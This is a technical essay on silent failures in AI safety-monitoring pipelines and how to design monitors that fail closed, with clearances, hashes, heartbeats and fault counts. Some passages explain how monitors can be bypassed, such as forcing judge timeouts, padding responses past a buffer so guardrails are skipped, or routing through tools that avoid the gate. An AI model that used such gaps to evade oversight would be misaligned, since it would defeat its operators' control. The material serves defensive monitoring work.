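If the gate b0·b1 is stuck at 0, the second row gives 00 instead of 10, which indicates a fault. The other three rows still give the right output. If the gate is stuck at 1, the last two rows give 11. A valid input doesn't lead to the wrong valid output in either case.

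Anderson and Metze (1973), in *Design of Totally Self-Checking Check Circuits for m-Out-of-n Codes*, extended the idea to codes in which every valid word has exactly m ones among its n digits. (A complementary pair is the case with one 1 among two digits.) They concluded that a checker for these codes doesn't need periodic tests to confirm that it can still detect errors. That would be an advantage over an alarm that somebody has to test by hand, but it depends on which inputs the checker receives.

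Suppose the second row of the table never occurs in normal operation, so the dead gate b0·b1 goes undetected. If b0 then sticks at 1, as in the worked example, the checker receives (1, 1) and (0, 1). The dead gate contributes 0 instead of 1, so c1 = 0 while c0 = 1, and the checker outputs 01, passing an invalid pair as valid. Balasubramanian and Prasad (2010) point out in *Totally self-checking checker modules revisited* that the guarantee fails when an invalid input coincides with a fault inside the checker.

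Missing inputs are common in practice. To check many pairs, engineers connect two-rail checkers in a tree, with the outputs of two checkers feeding a third. Every checker in the tree generally needs all four valid inputs. Garvie and Husbands (2019), in *Automatic Synthesis of Totally Self-Checking Circuits*, examined ten benchmark circuits, each protected by a duplicate and a standard checker tree. In six, normal operation did not fully exercise the tree, so the checker was not self-testing.

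One remedy is to change the signals on purpose, as the light curtain does. *High Speed and Highly Testable Parallel Two-Rail Code Checker*, by Omaña, Rossi and Metra, describes a checker whose two outputs swap values every half clock cycle, so a stuck output shows up within one cycle whatever the inputs are. Two valid input words are enough to reveal most other faults, however many pairs the checker handles. But no valid word reveals a transistor on an input that can no longer conduct, and a checker with that fault may fail to flag an invalid word. Omaña and colleagues suggest taking the checker out of service and feeding it invalid words to see whether it flags them, the kind of test Anderson and Metze hoped to make unnecessary.

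### Both signals must start at the source

A complementary pair shows only that two signals are opposite, and some serious errors leave them opposite. Someone who wants to run a machine with the door open can fasten a spare magnet to a magnetic door switch. Both contacts then move to their "door shut" positions, and the controller reads a valid 10. A broken mechanism that no longer moves with the door has the same effect. The contacts agree about the position of the switch, and neither one measures the position of the door. (One language model that answers two opposite questions about the same text has a similar weakness, since a misreading can affect both answers.)

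Swapping the two wires also keeps the signals complementary, so the controller reports no fault. It reads 01 with the door shut and 10 with it open, and the machine runs only while the door is open. Somebody would probably notice the machine's behaviour on the first day. The two meanings of "normally" make the mistake easier. Schneider Electric's *S_ChannelNC and S_ChannelNO inputs* specifies that, under one common wiring principle, the input labelled NC (normally closed) connects to a normally open contact and the input labelled NO (normally open) connects to a normally closed one.

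The easiest way to spoil a complementary pair is to generate the second signal at the receiving end. Suppose an installer runs only one wire from the door and adds an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, in the control cabinet. The controller receives A and its opposite, which differ whatever happens to the wire. If the wire breaks, the controller reads 01 and reports an open door. If the wire touches the supply, the controller reads 10 and lets the machine run with the door open. Comparing the two signals can reveal a broken inverter, but not a fault in the cable or the switch. An end-of-line resistor inside the panel is useless for the same reason.

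Both signals therefore have to start at the source and travel the whole path to where the controller compares them. Schneider Electric requires engineers to connect both inputs to the two-channel switch or sensor itself and forbids feeding either one a constant value. PLCnext requires one normally closed and one normally open contact.

Even two signals that start at the source can be wrong together if the same design produces both. Mitra and McCluskey, in *Which Concurrent Error Detection Scheme to Choose?*, measured this by simulating eight small circuits, each with a duplicate and a comparator. For every possible stuck wire, they searched for the second stuck wire that best hid the resulting errors, and calculated the share of wrong outputs that the comparator still detected. When the duplicate was an exact copy, the share was zero, because the same fault in both copies gives the same wrong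 answer. They then designed the second circuit to compute the opposite of each output, and inverted its results before the comparison. The comparator detected between 30% and 70% of the wrong outputs on average, depending on the circuit, and the pair took up at most 7% more chip area than two identical copies. These are worst-case pairs of faults, so the comparator should detect more of the errors that ordinary pairs cause. The inverters here are harmless, unlike the one in the control cabinet, because each circuit has already computed its own answer from the original input.

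## Where do AI monitoring pipelines turn a failure into a pass?

A fault in a door switch puts the wrong voltage on a wire, but a fault in an AI monitor more often produces an empty string, an empty list or a default value. The next program in the pipeline may treat any of these as "nothing found". Software manuals, bug reports and engineers' accounts contain examples of this at every stage from capture to the human reader.

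### Items the monitor never examines

Many companies send their language-model traffic through a gateway, a program that can also pass prompts and responses to a monitor. MuleSoft, an integration-software company, offers a gateway policy that sends them to Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a service that checks text against a company's rules. According to the policy's documentation, streaming responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model generates them, "are skipped and pass through without moderation". If a developer turns on streaming to make a chatbot feel faster, the policy stops checking the chatbot's responses with no visible sign of a failure.

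LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, a manual page for connecting another gateway to the same service, describes a different gap in capture. By default, the gateway submits message text and the results of tools, but not the tool calls themselves, because the service has no category for them. A coding agent's command to delete a company's backups is a tool call, so the monitor would never receive it unless the operator turned on an extra setting. The gateway is stricter with attachments. If a user attaches a PDF, which the service can't scan, the gateway rejects the whole request by default. The same product therefore fails closed for attachments and open for tool calls. (The biological-weapons classifiers that did not run on about 133 million of Anthropic's exchanges, as The Next Web reported, also never received the items.)

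Routing faults can also cause a check to be skipped on only some responses. LiteLLM, a gateway, lets an operator attach a guardrail to a single model. According to a bug report, it ran these guardrails on streaming responses but silently skipped them on non-streaming ones, so a developer who tested with streaming turned on would have seen the guardrail work. An earlier fix had covered only the check that runs before the model answers.

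### Empty prompts and empty rules

A monitor can also receive an item in a form it can't judge. Bedrock can check whether an answer contradicts a reference text, but only if it also receives that text and the user's question. By default, the gateway sends only the answer, and LiteLLM warns that a policy using this check then "never blocks anything", so even answers that contradict the reference text pass.

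A wrong label can have the same effect as missing text. Bedrock can apply different rules to users' input and a model's output. For example, a rule against revealing personal data can apply only to output. The developer shivamrawat1 found that the gateway labelled models' non-streaming responses as input. Bedrock therefore did not apply the output rules and returned the action "NONE", and the gateway let the responses through.

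A pipeline can also pass a check without running its code. The personal-assistant agent that Wu studied had 827 automated checks on its own operation by June 2026. Each check was a short piece of code in a configuration file. The program that ran the checks read the code from one field, but the code for 67 checks was in a field with a different name. For those 67, the program ran an empty string, which is valid Python that does nothing. The program counted any check that raised no error as a pass, so all 67 passed.

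The 67 checks, about 8% of the total, passed in this way for months. The operators discovered them when they tested a new rule by breaking what it was supposed to protect, and the rule still passed.

A programmer's account, *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block*, describes a similar fault in a scanner that searches for passwords and confidential names before each commit, or saved change to the code. A helper program supplied the list of patterns to search for, but it needed a package that was missing from some of the Python installations on the programmer's computer. When a session used one of those installations, the helper crashed and the scanner received an empty list, so it found nothing and allowed the commit. The helper printed an error message, but nobody noticed it. The default installation had the package, so the scanner worked in ordinary sessions.

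In both cases, "no check failed" was true because there was nothing to check. Logicians call such statements vacuously true, and a program that looks only for failures will treat them as a pass.

### Successful calls with nothing useful in them

A monitoring pipeline can pass an item when a model call fails. OpenAI publishes a library for adding guardrails to applications. According to its documentation, if a guardrail can't run, for example because its configuration names a model that doesn't exist, the library by default reports that the guardrail was not triggered, as it would for a harmless item, and the application continues. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the stricter alternative, which raises an error, "Fail-Secure Mode". Alarm engineers use "fail-safe" in nearly the opposite sense, for a circuit that goes into alarm when it breaks.

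Failed calls that appear to succeed are harder to catch. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a catalogue of gateway faults, points out that standard monitoring tools treat a 200 status code and an acceptable response time as success, although neither depends on what the response contains.

In their own tests, a program passed simulated conversations to language models. With five conversations running at once, the models kept track of nearly all of them, but with 100 they kept track of only about 28%. The program kept the conversation histories in a shared store, and while one conversation waited for a reply, another could overwrite its history. Some turns vanished, and fragments of one conversation appeared in another. Every request still returned 200, the HTTP code for success, and the fault was discovered only because the tests also scored the content of the replies. If a monitor's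 program had this fault, the monitor might judge a conversation that was missing its dangerous turn.

Pandey and Singh argue that most failures in this kind of software are silent, but only two of the five failures in their catalogue are. They say this is because silent faults rarely reach the bug trackers from which they took most of their cases. That explanation is plausible, but five entries are too few to test it.

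*The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet*, an undated account by an engineer, describes an AI system that reviews security alerts and posts a card about each one in a team chat room. The server running the main model died, and a backup model took over as planned. All of the backup's calls returned 200, the HTTP code for success, but its verdicts were empty. The code posted a card only if the verdict contained a "disposition" (benign, suspicious or malicious), so it silently dropped every alert.

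No cards had appeared for most of an hour when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day. The engineer then spent about twenty minutes looking for faults in the chat software before checking whether the main model was running. This system normally posted a card even for a harmless alert, which gave the colleague a clue that many operators lack. If it had posted cards only for malicious alerts, an hour without any would have seemed normal.

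### Misread verdicts and uncounted errors

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied how often small language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. A second model judged each answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The program that parsed these verdicts searched for "CORRECT" first. Because "INCORRECT" contains that string, the program recorded every answer judged incorrect as correct. The first run recorded 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect.

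The two researchers knew that this was impossible because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers and the model was too small to get every question right. An operator of an AI monitor might not be able to tell, because 190 acceptable items and no violations is a normal day's result when nearly all traffic is harmless.

A judging model may also give no verdict. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that judging models sometimes return a correctly formatted but empty reply, which is harder to detect than a reply the parser can't read. A judging model can also refuse to score an item, which is a particular concern for safety monitors because the model may be most likely to refuse the items with the most dangerous content.

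The way a program counts refusals can change the result. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when someone rewords the question. If refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect consistency score. The benchmark therefore records verdicts, refusals and malformed replies separately.

Wu found the same kind of mistake in the agent's audit. A check that found a problem got the status "fail", and a check that crashed got the status "error". The summary counted only "fail", so the audit reported that all the rules held even though some of its checks had crashed.

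*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes two faults in scripts that measured how often different kinds of agent action occur. The scripts discarded all items on which the classifier crashed or timed out, and kept no count of them. They also relied on a handwritten table that contained only 15 of the classifier's 33 labels. One of the missing labels was for deleting or transferring a code repository, so neither action could ever appear in the results.

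After a program parses a verdict, a setting can stop it from acting on the result. In one mode, Bedrock returns scores from 0 to 1 and the gateway blocks an item at 0.5 or above. According to LiteLLM, setting the threshold to "null" logs the scores without blocking anything. This is a reasonable way to test a new check, but it becomes a silent failure if everyone forgets to restore the threshold.

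*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study that tests AI agents repeatedly on the same tasks, reports that a misspelled server name in a configuration file could also turn a failed run into a pass by silently removing one of the checks on the agent's work. None of the 76 checks had the mistake, so it had not affected any results.

A program can even lose a violation it has already found. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* describes a second fault in the commit scanner, which remained after the programmer had fixed the first. The scanner used a filter to remove permitted matches. If the filter's own search pattern was invalid, the filter crashed and returned nothing. The script ignored the crash and treated every match as permitted.

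### Alarms and diagnostic tools that fail

In Wu's study, the gateway that carried the agent's messages once went down for nine hours, and three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter muted both notification channels, including the one for emergencies. A program that checked whether the gateway was running wrote a warning to a log but notified nobody. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was working. The operators later required alerts about the gateway to travel by a route that does not depend on it.

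An alert can also arrive without the information that would make it useful. For two days, an evening digest failed because the backup model provider's free quota had run out, but the error message was "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The provider's reply had included the cause, but three programs in a row each removed some of the explanation before the message reached a person.

The longest silent failure lasted 60 days and affected backups to an external drive. The operators rejected six explanations over several weeks before finding the cause, a macOS security restriction that stopped scheduled programs from accessing the drive. The same restriction had been blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the diagnostic program recorded as normal. The tools now record error messages separately and mark a blocked request as a finding of its own.

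### Errors that turn into believable text

Wu calls a failure "fail-plausible" when a system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false content. This is more deceptive than an empty result, which a reader may eventually notice.

In the clearest case, a malformed character in text the agent had collected cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error message to the output that the next program read as data. Another model call, meant to find themes across about 290 notes, therefore received lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. All the automated tests had passed. The most important fix was to send log messages to a separate output.

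Wu counts four incidents of this kind, but some fit the definition better than others. In the second, a model responded to an unrelated question by telling the user to change a security setting, based on an old system alert in the chat history. In the third, a model call failed, and an ordinary script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. In the last, a model received a list of research papers and announced a software release that had never happened. No error had occurred beforehand in that case; the model misinterpreted accurate material that had no label explaining what it was.

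A judging model could plausibly fail in the same way. If an error page replaced the agent's command in the prompt, the judge might score the page as harmless and add a sensible-looking explanation. A test for empty verdicts would not catch this. Wu's agent had its own reviewing model, which examined the previous day's output. The reviewer found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also had two bugs, one of which made it report a truncation that had not happened.

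### How common are silent failures?

Wu's study examines 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June 2026 in which the agent failed while every automated indicator looked normal. This definition covers more than broken monitors, since it includes failed backups and fabricated digests. The incidents contained at least 28 separate cases of an error that never reached a person in a usable form. Wu reports that the silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although the nine-hour outage would fall below that range.

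The failures that went undetected longest came from simple parts that did not fit together, and rarely from complicated code. In one incident, the operators built, tested and installed a new daily job but forgot to schedule it, so it never ran and never produced an error.

Wu estimates that a person reading the agent's output noticed about 70% of the failures, for instance because a digest seemed shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none. Wu acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because a failure that the tests caught would never have become a silent incident. A review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, and 12 had a type of cause that no check covered. Checks added afterwards protected at least partly against a repeat of 13.

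These figures describe one agent on one computer. Its owner and Claude, which helped build the agent, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer, and Claude also drafted the paper. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study leaves out every failure that was still silent when it ended, so the longest silent failure may have lasted more than 60 days. The individual faults are better evidence than the percentages, because the post-mortems and code are public and other engineers can look for the same faults in their own systems.

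Bajaj offers a broader count, based on 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, company post-mortems, academic papers and the press. An incident counts as "immediate" if an alert fired within minutes, "delayed" if someone discovered it within hours or days, and "silent" if it surfaced only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review weeks or months later. Nineteen of the 36, or 53%, were silent. (A further 14 incidents are composites that Bajaj constructed, and the 53% leaves them out.)

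Five of the 19 are failures of evaluation systems, a class that Bajaj defines as always silent. Without that class, the figure falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also favour incidents that did enough harm to reach a court or a regulator, and a timely alert may prevent such harm. The 53% may therefore be too high for AI failures in general. It also doesn't measure how often a monitor broke, because many of these systems may have had no relevant monitor.

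The labels are another weakness. Bajaj assigned them all. A second person, whose own paper Bajaj cites, labelled a sample of 20 and agreed on every one, but that test covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. The introduction gives *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer submitted citations invented by ChatGPT, as a leading example of an undetected failure, yet the dataset lists it as "delayed". The corpus also draws on the UK Post Office's Horizon scandal, which concerned conventional accounting software. One reference gives the identifier of Wu's paper with a different title and different authors. The count supports the conclusion that silent AI failures are common among publicly documented ones, but 53% is too precise.

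The table gives one documented failure for each stage of the pipeline.

| Stage | Failure | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The gateway skips streaming responses | Normal chatbot answers and no blocks |
| Routing | A model's guardrail doesn't run on non-streaming responses | A guardrail in the configuration and no blocks |
| Prompt or rule construction | 67 checks run an empty string | 67 passes |
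| Model call | A backup model returns empty verdicts | Green dashboards and a quiet chat room |
| Parsing | The parser reads "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" | 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones |
| Threshold or decision | The audit counts "fail" but not "error" | A message that all the rules hold |
| Alert | A quiet-hours filter mutes both channels | No notifications |
| Human reader | A model turns error messages into an analysis | A routine digest about a crisis that never happened |

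## How can a missing verdict be made to count as a fault?

Most of the faulty pipelines in the previous section worked like a normally open alarm loop, because an item passed unless the monitor flagged it. An engineer can turn such a pipeline into a normally closed loop by making the monitor send a verdict on every item. A harmless item gets a clearance, which means "examined and acceptable", and an item without a clearance does not count as passed.

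### What a clearance contains

Suppose a coding agent's commands go through a gate, a small program that executes them. When the agent issues a command to delete a company's backups, the gate gives the command an ID, sends a copy to the monitor and waits for a reply. The gate executes the command only if it receives a clearance that matches the command, comes from the right version of the monitor and arrives on time. If it accepted any reply that said "clear", a leftover reply to an earlier command could let this one run by accident.

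To check the match, both programs calculate a hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if any character of the text changes. The gate hashes the command it is about to execute, and the monitor hashes the text it has just put into the judging model's prompt. The hashes differ if a renamed field has left the prompt blank, or if the agent changes the command after getting clearance. The monitor has to calculate its own hash. If it just copied the gate's hash into its reply, the check would be as useless as an end-of-line resistor inside the panel, because the hashes would match whatever the judging model received.

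The hash should cover everything the gate releases. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, a manual page for the AISIX gateway, describes how content can pass through unchecked. On two of its routes, the gateway holds back a streaming response and extracts the text for checking. If a piece of the response is well formed but of a type the gateway doesn't recognise, the gateway extracts no text from it and relays it unchanged. A hash of the whole response would expose this gap because it would include the piece that a hash of the extracted text leaves out.

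The version covers the judging model, the prompt template and the threshold. If an update changed the judge's scale but not the threshold, the gate would reject every clearance from the new version until somebody tested and approved that version. The gate can still miss a change, because a provider may change a hosted model without changing its name.

A verdict that arrives after the deadline counts as missing. Choosing the deadline involves the same compromise as choosing the discrepancy time of a door switch. If 99.9% of verdicts arrive within three seconds, a three-second deadline produces one false fault per thousand commands even when the monitor is working normally. A ten-minute deadline would produce few false faults, but a failed monitor would go unreported for ten minutes. A monitor that reads records after the fact can have a deadline of hours.

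### Three verdicts instead of two

The function `lenient_check` treats an item as safe unless it finds a reason not to.

```
function lenient_check(command):
    try:
        reply = ask_judge(command)
        if reply contains "DANGEROUS":
            return "flagged"
    on error:
        write the error to a log
    return "safe"
```

The program reaches its last line and returns "safe" after a timeout, an expired access key, an empty reply or a refusal. It also returns "safe" when the reply is "harmful", because it looks only for "DANGEROUS".

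The function `strict_check` also has a default result on its last line, but that result is a fault. If nothing has arrived by the deadline, `wait_for_reply` returns an empty reply.

```
function strict_check(command):
    reply = wait_for_reply(command.id, deadline)
    if reply.verdict == "flagged":
        return FLAGGED
    if reply.verdict == "clear"
       and reply.hash == hash(command.text)
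       and reply.version == approved_version:
        return CLEAR
    return FAULT
```

Only one path leads to CLEAR, and it requires the verdict to equal "clear" exactly. This avoids the mistake of the parser that found "CORRECT" inside "INCORRECT". A flag doesn't have to pass the hash and version tests, because a flag from an outdated monitor is still worth checking. If `strict_check` crashes, it returns nothing, and the gate has to treat that as a fault too.

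A true-or-false value can't represent the third verdict. When a check crashes in the guardrails library in OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library by default returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it returns for a pass. Mend's *Error handling* describes another library that returns two values when a check crashes, `execution_failed=True` and `enforcement_triggered=False`. An application that reads both can tell a crash from a pass, but one whose developer knows only about `enforcement_triggered` will treat the crash as a pass.

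Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can send requests for extra permissions to a reviewing agent. This reviewer stands in for the human who would otherwise approve the requests (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*). According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the system reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the coding agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of all denials, so if it mistook a timeout for a denial, it might work around a problem that didn't exist.

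The statistics also have to distinguish a check that couldn't run from a real violation. When AISIX blocks a response because a check couldn't run, it can send the caller the code `guardrail_unavailable`. But its measurements of how long checks take label both cases "blocked". Operators have to filter on another label to separate them, because on an unfiltered chart an outage would look like a wave of attacks.

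Malformed replies also need a rule. Programs often ask a model for JSON, a common data format, and try to repair replies that are malformed. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026), a paper on software for running long-lived AI agents, argues that such repairs pile up and silently accept gradual changes in the format. The software instead checks each reply against a formal schema. If a reply doesn't conform, the software sends the model the error message and asks again, up to a set number of times. In a monitor, a reply that still doesn't conform after the last attempt would count as a fault.

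### Matching verdicts to actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a day.

| Verdict | Actions | Alarm-only report | Report with clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,940 | Nothing | 9,940 cleared |
| Flagged | 35 | 35 flags | 35 flags |
| No verdict | 25 | Nothing | 25 faults |

The monitor flagged 35 of the 9,975 actions it judged, or about 0.35%. If the 25 it didn't judge were typical, they would contain about 0.09 violations, and reviewing them could reasonably wait. But they may not be typical, because the judging model may have refused to judge the most dangerous actions or missed the deadline on a very long command. In the worst case, all 25 are violations, and there were 60 that day.

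The gate has to match verdicts to actions by ID, because comparing totals can miss an action that has no verdict. If a retry produces two clearances for one action while another action gets none, the number of clearances still equals the number of actions.

The number of actions should come from outside the monitoring system. Suppose a team adds a tool that bypasses the gate, and the agent uses it for 300 of its 10,300 actions. The gate would count only 10,000 actions and could account for all of them. The company's servers log what actually ran, so comparing their count with the gate's would reveal the 300 missing actions, unless the new tool also bypasses the servers' logs.

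AISIX has several gaps in its checks even when nothing in the gateway is broken. A guardrail checks only the traffic an operator attaches it to. If somebody deletes the model it was attached to, the attachment disappears and the guardrail checks nothing, although the dashboard marks it "Not attached". A guardrail on one model also doesn't run when a request goes to a group of models, even if the group passes the request to that model. Uploaded files aren't checked, and the fields for evidence of a check stay empty. API7 warns that an empty section there doesn't confirm coverage. If every request and file needed a clearance, each of these gaps would produce a fault the first time a request or file went through it.

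Sampling complicates the count because most items never need a verdict. If a monitor samples 25% of 10,000 actions a day at random, it should receive about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 43. If sampling stopped on a route that carries a tenth of the traffic, the expected number would fall by 250, which is easy to notice. At a sampling rate of 0.02%, the expected number is only two, and the monitor would receive none on about 14% of days even when everything is working. If the gate chooses the sample itself and records which actions are due a verdict, it can report each missing verdict, however low the rate.

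### Heartbeats and the Watchdog alert

When no items arrive, no clearances are due, so a monitor can stop working without triggering a fault. A fault report can also get lost before it reaches a person. A heartbeat, a signal that a system sends at regular intervals while it is working, helps with both problems.

Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, has a standard heartbeat called the Watchdog alert. An ordinary Prometheus alert fires when a measurement crosses a limit, such as ten faults in an hour. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, a training course page, explains how to build one that fires all the time, using the expression `vector(1)`, which always returns a result. Alertmanager, the program that delivers Prometheus's alerts, sends this one every few minutes to a service outside the company. That service notifies an engineer if the alert doesn't arrive on time.

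With a five-minute heartbeat interval and two minutes of slack, the notification arrives within about seven minutes of the pipeline breaking. It must use a separate channel because Alertmanager may be the part that failed. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*, a guide for engineers who respond to the alert's absence, lists misconfiguration, bad credentials, a wrong address and firewalls as likely causes. The outside service can also fail, so somebody should occasionally stop the heartbeat on purpose to check that the notification arrives.

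The useful part of this arrangement is easy to remove. According to Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts*, part of the documentation for its database, the product includes the Watchdog alert but sends it to a "null receiver", which notifies nobody, to avoid unnecessary noise. Unless the customer adds a receiver, no outside service detects when the alert stops, so somebody has to notice that it has vanished from a screen.

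A working Watchdog alert doesn't show that the AI monitor's flags are getting through. Its expression, `vector(1)`, doesn't use any measurements, so the alert keeps firing if the monitor stops reporting its flags to Prometheus. The alert also tests only its own route through Alertmanager, so it can arrive normally while real flags go to an archived chat channel.

A heartbeat from the monitor itself is better evidence that items are being judged, but it can mislead if a separate part of the program sends it. The part that judges items could freeze, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did, while the heartbeat continues. The heartbeat is more informative if it includes the time the monitor last finished judging an item.

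The table compares the Watchdog alert with clearances under five faults.

| Fault | Watchdog alert | Clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Alertmanager crashes | The outside service notifies an engineer | The gate records faults, but the messages may not arrive |
| The judging model returns empty replies | Keeps firing | Fault for each item |
| The monitor dies while there is no traffic | Keeps firing | Nothing until the next item |
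| A new tool bypasses the gate | Keeps firing | Nothing, unless somebody compares outside counts |
| The judging model clears everything | Keeps firing | Every item cleared |

Neither method detects the last fault, which resembles a stuck window contact. Detecting it takes a known-positive test, which gives the monitor an item it should certainly flag.

### What to do with an unchecked item

Once a fault is detected, the gate can fail open and release the item, or fail closed and hold it. It can also release the item and send a fault signal, similar to the trouble signal of a fire alarm. This third option differs from an ordinary fail-open design only if the signal reaches somebody who acts on it.

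Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, runs a content filter on the prompts and outputs of the OpenAI models it hosts, and Microsoft chose to release items when the filter fails to return a verdict. According to the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response still arrives with status 200, the HTTP code for success, but the `content_filter_results` field contains an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. Microsoft's June 2026 overview of its guardrails doesn't address outages.

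This fault signal is itself normally open. In Microsoft's basic example of a clean pass, the response contains no details from the filter. If the error is lost on the way, an unfiltered answer therefore looks like a clean pass.

The field's name has already created such a risk. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* page put the error in `content_filter_result`, without the final "s", and Microsoft still used that name in November 2025. A user's post on Microsoft Tech Community's *content filter* page reproduces a response from January 2025 that contained both fields. The error was in the singular field, the plural field was empty, and the reason given for the response ending was "stop", the normal value. The user reported getting the error on every output. An application that checked only the plural field would have found no error.

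A developer could instead require evidence that the filter ran. With an option called annotations, Azure returns a rating for each category of harm, such as "safe" for violence. An application can then treat any missing rating as a fault without having to find the error. In the January 2025 response, the prompt had a full set of ratings and the output had none, so this rule would have caught the problem under either field name.

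By default, Mend also releases items it couldn't check, but the developer can choose a strict mode that raises an error instead. Mend's *Enforcement* explains that the library also returns detected violations as ordinary results unless the developer changes a separate setting, so strict mode alone doesn't block them. With both settings at their defaults, an application that ignores the results would let through the items Mend couldn't check and those it flagged.

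Before its main safety check, Springdrift runs two probes on incoming text to see whether the text can hijack a language model. If a probe returns an error, Springdrift treats the result as inconclusive and passes the input to the remaining checks. It waits for three consecutive failures before emitting an event called `canary_probe_degraded`, which warns the operator that the model behind the probes may be malfunctioning.

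Waiting for three failures in a row avoids an alert for every brief network problem, but it can miss a steady partial failure. If two probes fail, one succeeds and the pattern repeats, two-thirds of the inputs go without a completed probe and no alert is raised. Counting failures over a longer period, such as five in the last hundred probes, would catch this. Springdrift recorded 714 timeouts across all its model calls in 23 days, so failed calls are common enough to matter.

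AISIX used to fail open by default but has failed closed since version 0.11.0. A guardrail that can't reach its checking service now blocks the request unless the operator has set it to fail open, in which case the gateway usually records the reason and counts the bypass. The setting `fail_open: true` previously had no effect on two kinds of guardrail, but API7 warns that it takes effect after an upgrade. Guardrails that used to refuse unreadable requests then start letting them through, even though nobody has edited the configuration.

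| System | Unchecked item by default | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's content filter | Goes through | An error in the response |
| OpenAI's guardrails library | Goes through | The verdict is the same as for a harmless item |
| Mend | Goes through | `execution_failed=True` |
| Springdrift's probes | Goes on to the remaining checks | An event after three consecutive failures |
| AISIX, since 0.11.0 | Blocked | A separate error code |

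### The cost of holding or releasing

If an AI system takes a million actions a day and its monitor is down 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 actions a day have no verdict. The operator has to either hold them or let them run unchecked.

The 0.1% average doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. If it comes as one 86-second outage a day, the gate can probably hold every action and retry. If it comes as a single outage of almost nine hours a year, about 365,000 actions arrive during that outage, and failing closed would stop the service for all of it.

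A simple comparison helps with the choice. Let c be the cost of holding one action, h the average harm from a violation, and v the share of actions that are violations the monitor would have caught. Holding an action is worthwhile if

v · h > c.

In the earlier example the monitor flagged 35 of 9,975 actions. If all the flags were correct, v is about 0.0035, and holding is worthwhile when a violation does more than 285 times as much harm as a delay. Deleting a company's backups easily does that much harm, but a rude sentence in a draft email probably doesn't.

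The gate can therefore apply different rules to different actions. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 unchecked actions are irreversible, such as deletions and payments. The gate holds those 20 and releases the other 980, recording a fault against each. When the monitor recovers, it checks the backlog, and each fault stays open until a verdict arrives. If the monitor flags an action late, somebody can still undo an edit to a file but can't recall a password that the agent has already posted online. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, and the gate wouldn't detect a mistake in that list.

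The comparison assumes that outages are unrelated to what the items contain. An attacker may be able to cause a fault on purpose, for example with a command so long that the judging model times out. If the gate fails open, the attacker can choose which items go unchecked. AISIX has a setting with this weakness. By default, it blocks a streaming response that exceeds its 256-kilobyte buffer. An operator can choose to release oversized responses instead, and the gateway then skips the remaining check without recording a bypass. Anyone who could make the model pad its answer could then get past the guardrail. Failing closed prevents this but lets the attacker stop the service.

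### Nuisance faults

A gate that holds items for no good reason gives people a motive to remove it. OpenAI ran into a similar problem with permission requests in Codex. According to Claw Times, a news site that summarised OpenAI's account, frequent requests led users to turn off the restrictions altogether, write rules that allowed whole categories of commands, or approve actions they didn't understand.

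OpenAI reports that sessions with its reviewing agent stop for a human about 200 times less often, and that the agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. If those approvals are right, nearly all the interruptions for human approval on the same actions would have been unnecessary. OpenAI was promoting a replacement for these approval requests, so it had a reason to emphasize their flaws. Still, it drew a similar lesson from building an automated code reviewer, concluding that avoiding false alarms matters more for usability than catching every bug.

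These examples concern approvals and flags rather than faults, but nuisance faults could plausibly be worse. A mistaken flag at least points to something in the item, whereas a fault gives the user no reason to think the item is dangerous. Even a single false positive can lead a developer to loosen a check, as when Brady exempted text typed by Springdrift's operator from some of the tests for hijacking. The exemption may be sensible, because an operator has good reasons to discuss the safety system, but Brady acknowledges that no systematic evaluation supported it.

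One or two retries remove many nuisance faults. If each call to the judging model fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, 500 of 10,000 actions would have no verdict without retries. One retry reduces this to 25, and a second to about one. During a real outage the failures aren't independent and retries help little, so the faults that remain are more likely to deserve attention. The gate should retry only when a verdict is missing. If it also retried flags, a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts would eventually clear a dangerous command.

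An 86-second outage should produce one message reporting 1,000 faults, sent to the engineers who maintain the monitor. The people who review flags can't repair an expired access key, and they may start to ignore a channel full of fault messages.

Somebody will occasionally need to bypass the gate, perhaps to restore a broken service while the monitor is down. A permanent off switch would recreate the original silent failure once everyone forgot about it. A safer bypass expires after an hour, and the gate still counts every action it lets through as unchecked. If somebody renews the bypass all day, the daily report shows 10,000 actions and no clearances.

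## How can known violations show that a monitor still works?
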